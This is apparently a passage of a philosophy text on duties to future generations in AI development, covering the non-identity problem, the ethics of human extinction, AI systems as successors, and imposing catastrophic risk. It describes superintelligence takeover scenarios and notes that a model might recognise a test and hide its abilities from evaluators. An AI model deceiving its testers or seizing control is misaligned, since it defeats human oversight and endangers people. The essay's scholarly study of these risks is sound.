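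A more serious problem concerns Mira's own parents. If bringing her into existence below the threshold harmed her, they harmed her too, and they could have avoided it by having no children. But it is hard to believe that parents living under a regime they did nothing to create act wrongly when they have a child whose life will be good overall. Parfit makes a similar comparison in his 2017 essay. Any child Sarah has will die at 40 of a disease with no earlier effects. Clare will have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare ought to wait. If Clare does not wait, she treats her child the same way Sarah treats hers, so Parfit concludes that Clare's act must be wrong because she rejected a better alternative.

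Mira's parents are like Sarah, and the society that chose fast development is like Clare. One can still say they treated Mira differently, because the society enriched itself at her expense and her parents did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account of this kind, in which the wrong is unfair exploitation. It fits the example fairly well, but it would not cover a society that rushed into AI out of carelessness and gained nothing.

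### Impersonal principles

If the objection depends on the better alternative, we can compare the two futures. In 1983 Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who could have lived, whether or not they are the same people. By this principle, fast development leads to a worse future, because Mira and her contemporaries are worse off than Tomas and his would have been.

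But AI could easily change how many people live. Suppose that slow development leads to 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 80 on some scale, while fast development leads to 50 billion people at 20. The totals are

10 billion × 80 = 800 billion and 50 billion × 20 = 1,000 billion.

If total wellbeing is what matters, the future without human control is better. On this view, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would also be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

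Judging by the average avoids this and favours slow development here, but it has strange results elsewhere. It counts against having a very happy child if everyone else is happier still, and it implies that adding people who suffer slightly less would improve a world in which everyone is in torment. Other philosophers subtract value for any life below a critical level, even if it is worth living. According to the encyclopedia, they may have to prefer adding some lives not worth living to adding a larger number that are worth living but fall below the level.

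If fast AI development is wrong only because the future contains less well-being, we have shown that the society failed to make things better, but not that it wronged Mira. The objection then rests on the duty of beneficence instead of the stricter duty not to harm. People who think a company must not endanger others for profit, but need not make large sacrifices to improve the world, could therefore regard its duty to later generations as fairly weak.

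### Parfit's wide principle

Parfit came to think that recommending an impersonal principle had been a bad mistake. In his last essay on the subject, left unfinished when he died in January 2017, he tries to explain in person-affecting terms why choices like Clare's are wrong.

Parfit first argues that causing someone to have a life worth living gives them an "existential benefit". The usual objection is that a benefit must leave you better off than you would otherwise have been, and never existing would not have been worse for you. Parfit replies that most good things in life are good in themselves. Friendship, for example, is good for you because of what it is like, not merely because loneliness is worse. Similarly, your life can be good for you even though, if you had never lived, nobody would have been there to miss it.

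On Parfit's Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Fast development gives Mira a good life but benefits her less than slow development would have benefited Tomas, so the fast future is worse in that respect. When the number of people also differs, Parfit separately considers how much an outcome benefits people in total and how much it benefits each person. In the example with 10 and 50 billion people, the fast future provides 25% more benefit in total but only a quarter as much to each person. Parfit thinks much greater benefits to each person can outweigh a slightly greater total benefit, so he would presumably prefer the slow future.

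He doesn't say precisely how to weigh these considerations. For example, it is unclear what his principle would imply if AI systems kept a trillion people at 20, which would make the total benefit 25 times as great as under slow development. The encyclopedia similarly criticizes several theories that combine different values, because nobody can test them until their supporters explain how to balance those values.

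Parfit's principle also does not give Mira a complaint, although it is a reason to prefer slow development. The principle refers to benefits to people, but the objection is that someone else would have received a larger benefit than Mira did. Parfit accepts this. He thinks an act can be wrong because of what an alternative would have done for people who never exist.

### Pummer's reasons against creating suffering

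Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, looks for the objection in Mira's own life. Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which tend to make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can make an act acceptable despite reasons against it without making it obligatory. If you would lose your legs by saving a stranger, you have a permitting reason not to save them, though saving them would also be permissible.

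Pummer claims that the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. So the happiness can make it permissible for parents to have a child whose life will contain some suffering, but parents don't have to have a happy child.

To see how this solves the non-identity problem, suppose you can create Amy, Bobby, or nobody. Both children would have 60 years of happiness, but Amy would also suffer for six months. If Amy were the only possible child, her happiness would make it permissible to create her. But it doesn't make it permissible to create her *rather than Bobby*, because he would be just as happy. Her suffering therefore makes it wrong to choose her. Amy can have a complaint about those six months and still be glad to be alive.

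The same reasoning applies to the society's choice. Mira would suffer for five years and Tomas for one, and she would have ten fewer years of happiness than he would. Nothing about her life makes it permissible to create her instead of him, so fast development would be wrong if only the effects on later generations mattered. Pummer takes no position on whether creating Amy wrongs her, and says little about how to weigh such reasons against the interests of people who already exist. The society would have to decide how to weigh them before it could use the view to justify letting patients die while it waited.

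Pummer's answer is less helpful if the AI systems are good at keeping people content. Suppose Mira had 40 years of happiness and no suffering, while Tomas had 60 years of happiness and one year of suffering. There would then be no reason, for Mira's own sake, not to create her, and the society could permissibly choose either future. Pummer accepts this kind of result and suggests that people find it implausible partly because they cannot really imagine a life with nothing bad in it.

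In more realistic cases, both lives would contain suffering. If the amounts were equal, Pummer's first two claims would not yet explain why it is wrong to create the less happy person. Pummer therefore adds that happiness can "silence" reasons based on suffering, meaning that it weakens them. Bobby's additional happiness would partly silence the reason against creating him instead of Amy, but Amy has no additional happiness to weaken the reason against creating her instead of Bobby. This makes it wrong to create Amy. By the same reasoning, a loss of control that made people's lives less happy but no more painful could still be wrong.

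Whether Mira has a complaint depends largely on whether living under systems that people cannot remove is bad in itself. Pummer uses "suffering" broadly for anything that counts towards making a life not worth living, even if it is not painful. If being ruled in this way is suffering in that sense, Mira has a complaint even if she is cheerful, but she has none if it is merely the absence of a good thing, self-government. The same question arose with the threshold account, in deciding whether people are entitled to just institutions as well as to food and medicine.

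### Where the problem has no grip

The non-identity problem arises only for people whose existence depends on the choice, so it does not apply to anyone already alive or conceived. If an AI system released tomorrow injured a child now in the womb, that child would have been better off without the release. The problem also does not apply to later victims of decisions that hardly affect who is born, such as the engineer's decision to skip an overnight test.

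It also has little force if people's lives are not worth living. Suppose AI systems kept Mira in constant agony for 50 years. Parfit says such a life is bad for the person who lives it, and that we can say this without claiming she would have been better off not existing. A few philosophers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare existing with never existing, so causing someone to exist cannot wrong them, however terrible their life. This is very hard to believe, because a decision to fill the world with people in agony seems about as clear a wrong as there could be. People who accept opposing theories of benefit can agree that it is wrong.

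The timing of a harm matters because most people who will be alive in the near future are alive now. The world has more than eight billion people and roughly 130 million births a year, so about 85% of the people alive in ten years will be people who are alive today. In 20 years the share will still be about three quarters. Some of those not yet conceived will also be born whichever policy a government or company adopts, since a policy takes time to affect everyone's life. If an AI system causes a catastrophe within a few decades, many or most of its victims can therefore make the ordinary complaint that they would have been better off if nobody had built it.

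This is why short AI timelines (forecasts that very powerful systems will arrive soon) weaken the non-identity defence. The victims of a disaster in the 2030s would include people now at school, whereas nearly all the victims of one two centuries away would owe their existence to choices made in the meantime. Heyd argues more generally that an act that harms people whose existence depends on it often harms others too. For example, someone who buries glass before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child as well as their own.

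The complaints of these earlier victims could be enough to make fast development wrong, but they do not become stronger as the number of people like Mira grows. There would be no such complaints if everyone alive at the time of the choice gained on balance, as Bostrom thinks might happen if a superintelligence cured diseases and reversed ageing. Parfit's Risky Policy has the same pattern of early gains and late losses. If AI followed this pattern, an objection to building it would have to rest on a threshold that includes self-government, on the better lives that other people would have had, or on the suffering in the lives of people who are nevertheless glad to exist.

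## Whether human extinction wrongs people who never come to exist

Mira and the woman whom the water system poisons are both alive at some time, so anyone who objects on their behalf can point to a life that goes badly in some respect. But if a superintelligence killed everyone in 2060, nobody would be alive in 2100 to suffer from it, and a duty not to harm the people of 2100 would seem to protect no one. The usual reply to De George does not help here, because these people will never exist and so will never have rights. It would apparently follow that a company that injured later generations would treat them worse than a company that prevented them from ever existing.

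### Going extinct and being extinct

In examining extinction by superintelligence, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is the event or process in which the last people die, and being extinct is the resulting condition in which no people exist. Just as someone might fear the pain of dying but not mind the thought of being dead, a person can object to the way humanity would end without objecting to a world without humans.

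Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, nothing else about extinction is bad, so a catastrophe that kills everyone differs from other catastrophes only in having more victims. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad because the world would then lack things such as happiness, art or science. On a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, usually because it would end human suffering or the damage people do to nature.

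Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view and doubts predictions of doom, imagines several ways a superintelligence might end humanity. It might attack with drones and engineered germs while sabotaging farms and banks. It might kill everybody in an instant, without pain or warning. Or it might persuade everybody that having children is wrong, so that the last people die of old age some 120 years later.

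| | Violent attack | Instant, painless death | Free choice to have no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Extremely bad | Very bad, if death harms the person who dies | Not bad |
| Further-loss view | Extremely bad, often mainly because of what follows | Also extremely bad | Very bad, though nobody dies early |
| Pro-extinctionist view | A terrible event with a better condition after it | Usually a bad event with a better condition after it | Better than continuing |

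Epicurus held that death cannot be bad for us, since we no longer exist once it has come. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has no objection to instant, painless annihilation. But the same reasoning would excuse the painless murder of one sleeping person, which few people would accept.

In the voluntary case, much depends on whether people choose freely. Torres specifies that the superintelligence uses good arguments and no coercion. But a system able to talk eight billion people out of having children could perhaps do it with bad arguments too. People who gave up having a family because they were deceived would have lost something they wanted, and an equivalence theorist could object to that.

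An equivalence theorist can also think that extinction is worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. In an ordinary disaster, people can console themselves that the world will go on. Torres argues that if they knew it wouldn't, they might feel a despair that other catastrophes do not cause. Mary Shelley described something like this in *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else in a plague. Even a voluntary extinction might be hard on the last people. David Benatar, the best-known living pro-extinctionist, suggests that having some further children might be justified to make the decline easier to bear.

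Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, not because they are killed. Most other pro-extinctionists agree. A company therefore could not appeal to their views to defend an AI system that might kill everybody, even though they would think the world was better afterwards.

### Peace, 99% and 100%

The most influential argument for a further-loss view comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Parfit expects most people to think that the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

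Deaths alone would not support him. With a population of eight billion, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion people, and the larger war kills only 80 million more. Parfit appeals to what would happen afterwards. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If we take it to be 5,000 years old and compress the billion years into a day, civilisation so far has lasted

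5,000 / 1,000,000,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.43 seconds.

The survivors of the smaller war might recover, and humanity might live out the rest of its possible history, but the larger war would leave no survivors.

To see how much the future must matter for Parfit to be right, let *D* be how bad it is that everyone now alive dies, and let *F* be the value of the future that would then be lost. Suppose that badness is proportional to the number of deaths and that survivors eventually recover completely. The smaller war has a badness of 0.99*D*, and the larger war has a badness of *D* + *F*. The difference between the wars is therefore 0.01*D* + *F*, and this is greater than 0.99*D* if

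*F* > 0.98*D*.

So the difference between the wars is the greater one if losing the whole future is about as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. On an equivalence view, losing the future adds nothing to the badness of the deaths. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, it adds an enormous amount. Losing even one further generation as large and as happy as ours would probably be enough to make the difference between the wars greater, because the total view counts the whole life of a person who is never born, but only the remaining years of a person killed at 30.

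Parfit says two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong in one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of crimes. The other group cares little about the sum of happiness but values the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in later centuries. Torres adds further losses that people have proposed, such as the memory of everyone who has died, or the only beings in the known universe who can act for moral reasons. The second loss is roughly why Hans Jonas thought we have a duty to preserve humanity. McMahan (1986) made a related complaint that the Cold War debate over whether it was better to be "red or dead" left out the effects of a nuclear war on future generations.

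Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison to members of the British public, in which the smaller catastrophe killed 80%. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought that the difference between the two catastrophes was the greater one. The figure was 50% in a group reminded that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and 77% in a group told that survivors would go on to build a world better than ours in every way. The American results were similar, though lower. With an 80% catastrophe, anybody who reasons as above should agree with Parfit if *F* is greater than 0.6*D*. But since a brief reminder more than doubled the share who agreed with him, many people in the original group had probably not thought about the future, rather than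 deciding that it was worth less than this.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of respondents in three surveys, two American and one Chinese, thought it would be bad if humanity died out within a century, while 7% to 9% thought it would be good. Respondents tended to call extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering. This is weak evidence for a further-loss view, because a painless extinction may still kill billions of people, and most equivalence theorists object to that as well. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly are better evidence. Besides the pain of the dying, they included the loss of all human progress and a failure in our duty to protect future generations. Many people therefore seem to believe in a further loss, even if they give it less weight than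 Parfit did.

### Making people happy and making happy people

We cannot learn from surveys whether the absence of later people is bad. In his last essay, Parfit tries to isolate this question with an example in which nobody dies early. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when they have all died, human history ends. This is rather like the success Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring, except that these people leave no successors.

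If an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only when it is worse for someone, then there is nothing to regret in people never coming to exist. Parfit thinks both principles are deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve, though he admits this isn't obvious. His main evidence against them is the case of Clare, who ought to wait and have a different child who would live longer.

Clare's case does not settle the matter, because somebody will exist whatever she does. Someone can agree that it is better for the happier child to exist than the less happy one, but deny that it is better for a happy child to exist than no child. Parfit treats these as separate questions and calls cases of the second kind harder. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from one to seven,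 close to the midpoint.

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that even a utilitarian should deny that extinction wrongs people who never come to exist. On his view, happiness matters because it is good for people, so our duty to make people happy doesn't require us to create more of them. He thought nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided to have no children, and he concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going.

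Most people also think it is wrong to have a child whose whole life would be agony. Together these beliefs form the procreation asymmetry, according to which the misery in a possible life is a reason not to create it, but the happiness is no reason to create it. The usual explanation is that if a couple have a miserable child, someone exists who suffers, whereas if they don't have a happy child, no one exists to miss out on the happiness. Critics reply that the couple must decide before the child exists. If they should consider the child's future misery at that point, it is hard to see why they should ignore its future happiness.

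The asymmetry causes trouble when we apply it to humanity as a whole. Suppose that the next generation would have 1,000 members, of whom 990 would be glad to be alive and ten would be wretched. If the misery of the ten counts against creating this generation and the happiness of the 990 does not count in favor, it would be better to have no next generation, and the same would hold for every later one. The asymmetry, which seemed only to free couples from a duty to have children, would then imply that extinction is desirable. Benatar accepts a conclusion of this kind. He thinks that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it.

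One can avoid Benatar's conclusion by holding, as Pummer does, that a life's happiness can make creating it permissible but never required. People would then be free to carry on the species or let it die out. This seems the most natural way to hold the asymmetry, though it implies that Parfit's long-lived people do nothing wrong.

### Contractualism and people with no complaint

Contractualists, who think that an act is wrong if it breaks principles no individual could reasonably reject, reach a similar position by another route. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking that extinction would be wrong:

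- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them various psychological traumas.

She argues that contractualists can admit only the last two. Individuals can reject a principle because of how it affects them, and no principle affects someone who never exists. Civilisation isn't an individual, so its loss does not count in its own right either, although people who would despair at the thought of it can object for that reason.

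Under contractualism, it is wrong for an AI system to kill everyone, because each victim could reject a principle that allowed it. Extinction is permissible if everyone willingly remains childless. The case is harder if most people want no children but a minority dread growing old in an emptying world. The minority would have a complaint, but the others could object more strongly to a principle that required them to have children against their will, so a contractualist would probably still permit the extinction.

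Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both deny that preventing happy lives makes extinction wrong. They assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) draw on Parfit to reply that Finneron-Burns's and Frick's moral theories do not require this assumption. If existing can benefit a person, possible people might have an "existential" claim to that benefit.

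It is hard to say who would hold such a claim. If humanity survives, later people exist and their claim has been met. If humanity dies out, the claim goes unmet, but nobody ever exists to hold it. There would also be very many such claims, since any couple who stopped at two children would be refusing the claim of a possible third. A defender could answer that parents usually have strong reasons of their own for stopping, while a company that risked extinction for profit would have weaker ones. That might explain why the company acts wrongly and the parents do not, but it does not identify anyone who holds the claim.

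### The people alive at the end

Even if an equivalence view is correct and nobody has a claim to be brought into existence, a company still has a duty not to cause extinction. It owes this duty to everyone who would be alive at the time, including people not yet born today. If a system released in 2026 killed everyone in 2060, about ten billion people might die. At the present birth rate, more than four billion of them would have been born after the release.

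The victims born after the release will exist, so the reply to De George works for them. The puzzle about extinction concerns only people whom the catastrophe prevents from being born. The non-identity problem arises again only for victims who would not have existed without the company's technology.

So the dispute about extinction affects how strong the reasons behind the duty are and which dangers a developer should work on first, but it does not decide whether the duty exists. For example, a laboratory might be able to fund only one of two precautions. The first lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people by two percentage points, which prevents about 158 million expected deaths if eight billion people are alive. The second lowers the chance of extinction by one point, which prevents 80 million. An equivalence theorist would choose the first, but someone who agrees with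 Parfit would choose the second, because it does more good whenever *F* is greater than 0.98*D*, the same threshold as in the comparison of the two wars.

### AI systems as the next generations

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but a superintelligence that did so would still exist and might create others. Some people in the AI industry regard such systems as our rightful successors. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed us all, given that humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital beings.

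Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, uses this possibility to criticise a common argument for delay. The argument is that an existential catastrophe would destroy almost all future value, while a delay merely postpones it, so that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. Barnett objects that this suits asteroids much better than AI. A utilitarian who is impartial between species must also count the well-being of conscious machines. Let *H* be the value of the future if humans keep control, and *A* its value if AI systems replace them. If a delay lowers the probability of replacement by *p*, the long-term gain is

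*p* × (*H* − *A*).

For an asteroid, *A* is zero and the gain is *pH*. If AI systems would live as well as our descendants and in equal numbers, *A* equals *H* and there is no gain. Barnett accepts that the death of everybody now alive would be terrible, but that is a loss to existing people, whom a delay would also harm by postponing medical advances. He accepts that a utilitarian might be able to defend delay, for example by showing that AI systems would not be conscious. But he thinks that supporters of delay have seldom produced the evidence, and he suspects them of valuing the human species for its own sake. In his view, replacement by machines might not be much worse than each generation dying and being replaced by the next.

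The comparison with ordinary generations is weaker than it looks, because parents normally raise their successors and pass on much of what they care about, and their children do not kill them. The argument also needs *A* to be very close to *H*. If the human future is as valuable as these utilitarians suppose, even a 1% shortfall would be an immense loss. Barnett replies that nobody knows whether the shortfall exists, since a machine civilisation might equally turn out better than ours.

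Whether machines could take our place also depends on what we are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli compares two theories. If each of us is a biological organism, a machine made of silicon cannot be one of us. If each of us is a mind, and minds do not require living tissue, some AI systems might be like us in this respect. A takeover by such systems could then kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without making us extinct, although it would still be mass murder. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the right kind of consciousness. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers who discuss extinction use the term in the title in many ways. Her own definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, because it may matter to us that our successors have such bodies. Sauchelli replies that this preference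 needs a justification.

Barnett's argument requires only that machines have lives that can go well, not that they be human, but even a machine that is a person might not have such a life. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) argues from Rawls's later work that a being is a person if it has a sense of justice and a conception of what is good. An AI system could in principle have both without being sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Such a system could make claims on us, yet for a utilitarian who values only pleasant experience, a galaxy full of non-sentient persons would contain nothing of value. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think that today's systems are not persons and that future ones will not be unless developers deliberately design them that way, so a system that escaped control by accident would be unlikely to be a successor of this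 kind.

In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that they favour humans. They say they care about minds of every kind but oppose rushing to build superintelligence. They fear that a superintelligence built this way might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. It would probably use the available resources for some goal of its own and prevent other civilisations from arising. In a parable by Soares, an AI system kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

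Their strongest point is that people who wait can still create machine successors later, when they understand better which minds would flourish, so *H* includes the value of those successors. Since a takeover cannot be undone, this gives a utilitarian some reason to wait even if Barnett is right that we know little about *A*. The argument does not show how long to wait, and the more pessimistic part of their case rests on a disputed prediction about what goals AI systems will have. Barnett expects training on human data to influence these systems' values, which might bring them closer to ours than those of Soares's puppeteer.

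Other critics of Barnett see no need to be impartial. They argue that humans have preferences about the future, and that most want humanity to continue and have no similar wish for AI descendants. A contributor to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an online discussion of Barnett's views, cares about the preferences he would endorse on reflection, and thinks other humans might reach similar ones if they reflected. Barnett replies that if people cared so much about humanity's survival, they would save far more of their income for later generations. This is poor evidence, because a family's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives, and people might vote quite differently from how they save if asked to accept a higher risk of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life.

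Preferences of this kind give living people a complaint against anyone who would replace humanity without their consent. On a contractualist view, their distress at the prospect would count too. But this complaint does not depend on any claim of people who never come to exist. It would also lose its force if people came to prefer machine successors, as some already do.

If AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, building them might harm them. Beckers (2017), in *AAAI*, argues that this is itself a reason not to build them. He defines supersuffering as suffering greater than that of all living humans combined, and thinks we cannot rule out that an AI system would be capable of it. A fast system might go through years of experience in a few seconds, and a programming error could multiply its pain a thousandfold. Beckers considers the possible suffering so great that even a small probability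 of it outweighs the expected benefits to humans. He thinks the chance of equally extreme pleasure does not cancel this risk, because we deserve more blame for causing suffering than praise for causing the same amount of pleasure. He concludes that humanity should not attempt to create an AI, although he thinks a conscientious researcher might do better to stay in the field than to leave it to people who care less. Beckers says we may still do other things that could lead to terrible suffering in the distant future because every alternative carries the same danger, whereas not building AI would certainly prevent machines from suffering. But having no more children would just as certainly prevent later humans from suffering. Unless Beckers accepts Benatar's view that we should stop having children, he needs another reason why the risk of a wretched life should rule out creating machines but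 not people.

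## When it is wrong to impose a risk of catastrophe

If a company's AI system killed everyone alive in 2060, almost any moral view would condemn the result. But when the company decides whether to release the system, it knows only that this might happen, and if nothing goes wrong, it will have harmed nobody. A duty not to harm does not settle whether the company may take that risk, because people risk each other's lives whenever they drive, cook or light a fire.

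### Toasters and revolvers

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that the man has not harmed her but still seems to have violated her rights. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and no amount of fun could justify what he did. So people seem to have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed.

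Making toast puts a neighbour at risk, since the toaster might start a fire that kills her, though the chance may be one in billions. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against such risks would drastically restrict everyone's freedom to act.

Perhaps the right covers only risks above a threshold, such as one in 500,000. Smith thinks this fails too. Suppose the man picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. With six chambers, his chance of killing his neighbour is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet firing at her is still outrageous. A threshold also gives strange advice about pollution. If a landowner tips a toxic chemical into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. The threshold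 forbids the pond and permits the river, although the chance that the river will harm somebody is, if the risks are independent,

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

The difficulty is worse when the risk is extinction, because a limit on the risk to each person does not distinguish between harming a few people and killing everyone. An AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody is no more dangerous to each individual than the polluted river. But the river would probably harm one or two people, whereas the system, if it killed anyone, would kill everyone and end human history.

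The philosopher David McCarthy holds that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Similarly, someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's large stockpile. Smith replies that rights carry very little weight if a wish for toast can outweigh them. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines a version of the view on which anyone who infringes a right owes compensation. This suits car accidents, but if a company caused extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

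Smith proposes that risk depends on what is normal as well as what is probable. If a toaster kills someone, something unusual has happened that needs explaining, whereas a loaded revolver that fires is working normally. On this approach, much depends on which case an AI system seizing control would more closely resemble. If unaligned systems form goals of their own, as Häggström expects, a takeover seems more like the revolver firing. A developer who thinks that existing training methods usually work would see a takeover as a malfunction, like the toaster's.

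### Counting expected deaths

Häggström's taxi driver has a poor reason for offering to jump the opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes, but if the people in the car have 40 years left on average, a 1% risk of death shortens each person's expected life by nearly five months.

The head of an AI company in his comparison is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release the model GPT-5. Häggström thinks that the unknown probability, the greater stakes and the lack of consent all make Altman's duty to hold back greater than the driver's. This is doubtful in the case of the stakes, because they include the good the model might do. The 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction sound prohibitive. But for a person with 40 years left, such a chance is an expected loss of only

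40 × 525,600 minutes × 0.000001 ≈ 21 minutes.

A useful product might easily save each person more time than that. So if only the living count, and we add up gains and losses, the risk could be worth taking. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, one reason to distrust such sums is that they don't distinguish between risking your own life for some advantage and risking somebody else's.

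The result changes if future people count. One can reach Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible people on Earth by supposing that the planet stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century:

1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10<sup>16</sup>.

By this calculation, a one-in-a-million risk carries an expected loss of ten billion lives, which Häggström calls a death toll. But people who never exist do not die, and someone who holds an equivalence view of extinction would not count them.

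The estimate is of how many people could live, which may be far more than the number we should expect. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes every year, it would last another 1,000 years on average. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that makes 130 billion future people, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 130,000 lives. This is still 16 times the expected loss among people alive today, but far less than ten billion.

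Bostrom also gives much larger estimates, which assume that people will settle other galaxies or that computers will run human minds. If 10<sup>42</sup> people could live, even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of losing that future would mean an expected loss of a trillion lives. Häggström suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. If he is right, taking these calculations literally would rule out even ordinary acts like crossing a street.

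Häggström hesitates to rely on calculations that multiply a minute probability by a vast number of lives, because they resemble Pascal's wager and decision theorists still disagree about whether they are valid. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, however unlikely they thought it, because the possible reward was infinite. Häggström would give very serious weight to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive, but he will not declare it wrong to impose that risk on that basis alone, or say how large a benefit would justify it.

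His case against the AI companies doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. He thinks the present danger is well into double-digit percentages, and he notes that in 2023 Amodei put it at 10% to 25%. At 10%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 800 million, so refusing the gamble is not Pascalian. But these estimates are for the development of AI as a whole, not for any particular model, so a company could accept them and still think its next release quite safe.

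### Acting on doubtful evidence

Nobody can calculate the real probability for a particular model either. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that almost all decisions are like this, because people know exact probabilities only in idealised cases such as fair dice. Even when experts supply a number they may be mistaken, and for everyone else that possibility may be the larger part of the danger. Suppose an expert calculates that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the overall risk is

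0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or eleven times the expert's figure.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced this kind of doubt when they wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated, and in their written report they concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the first test in July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on its model GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also asked for more research.

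We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the physicists did not know this when they ran the test. People have to act on what they know, so the test was still a risk in the sense that matters for judging their decision. The same is true of what the man with the revolver did, even if the bullet was never in line with the barrel.

Hansson also uses a revolver as an example. After checking that it is empty, he might say that he *knows* it is, but he could still reasonably refuse to let someone aim it at his head and pull the trigger. The more a person stands to lose, the more evidence they can demand. Scientists normally put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists. Hansson thinks this is right for science, but that it would be irrational, and perhaps immoral, for a decision-maker to ignore early signs of danger because they fall short of scientific proof.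 This moderate principle of precaution requires some evidence of danger, and it supports Häggström's demand that developers show a system to be safe enough before they release it.

Häggström doubts that developers can at present prove their models safe. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons, but no set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A model that recognised a test might also hide what it could do. The results are therefore trustworthy only if the model is neither able nor inclined to deceive its testers, which the tests were supposed to help establish. The testers also have to run the model before they know that running it is safe. Häggström calls the procedure largely circular and so, strictly speaking, useless. That goes too far, since a test that reveals a danger is still informative. But his criticism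 does weaken the case of a developer who has to prove safety, because that developer must rely on tests that reveal no danger.

### The Faust parameter

Even perfect tests would not determine how much risk a company may take. In *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, wrote that his own might be as high as 2%.

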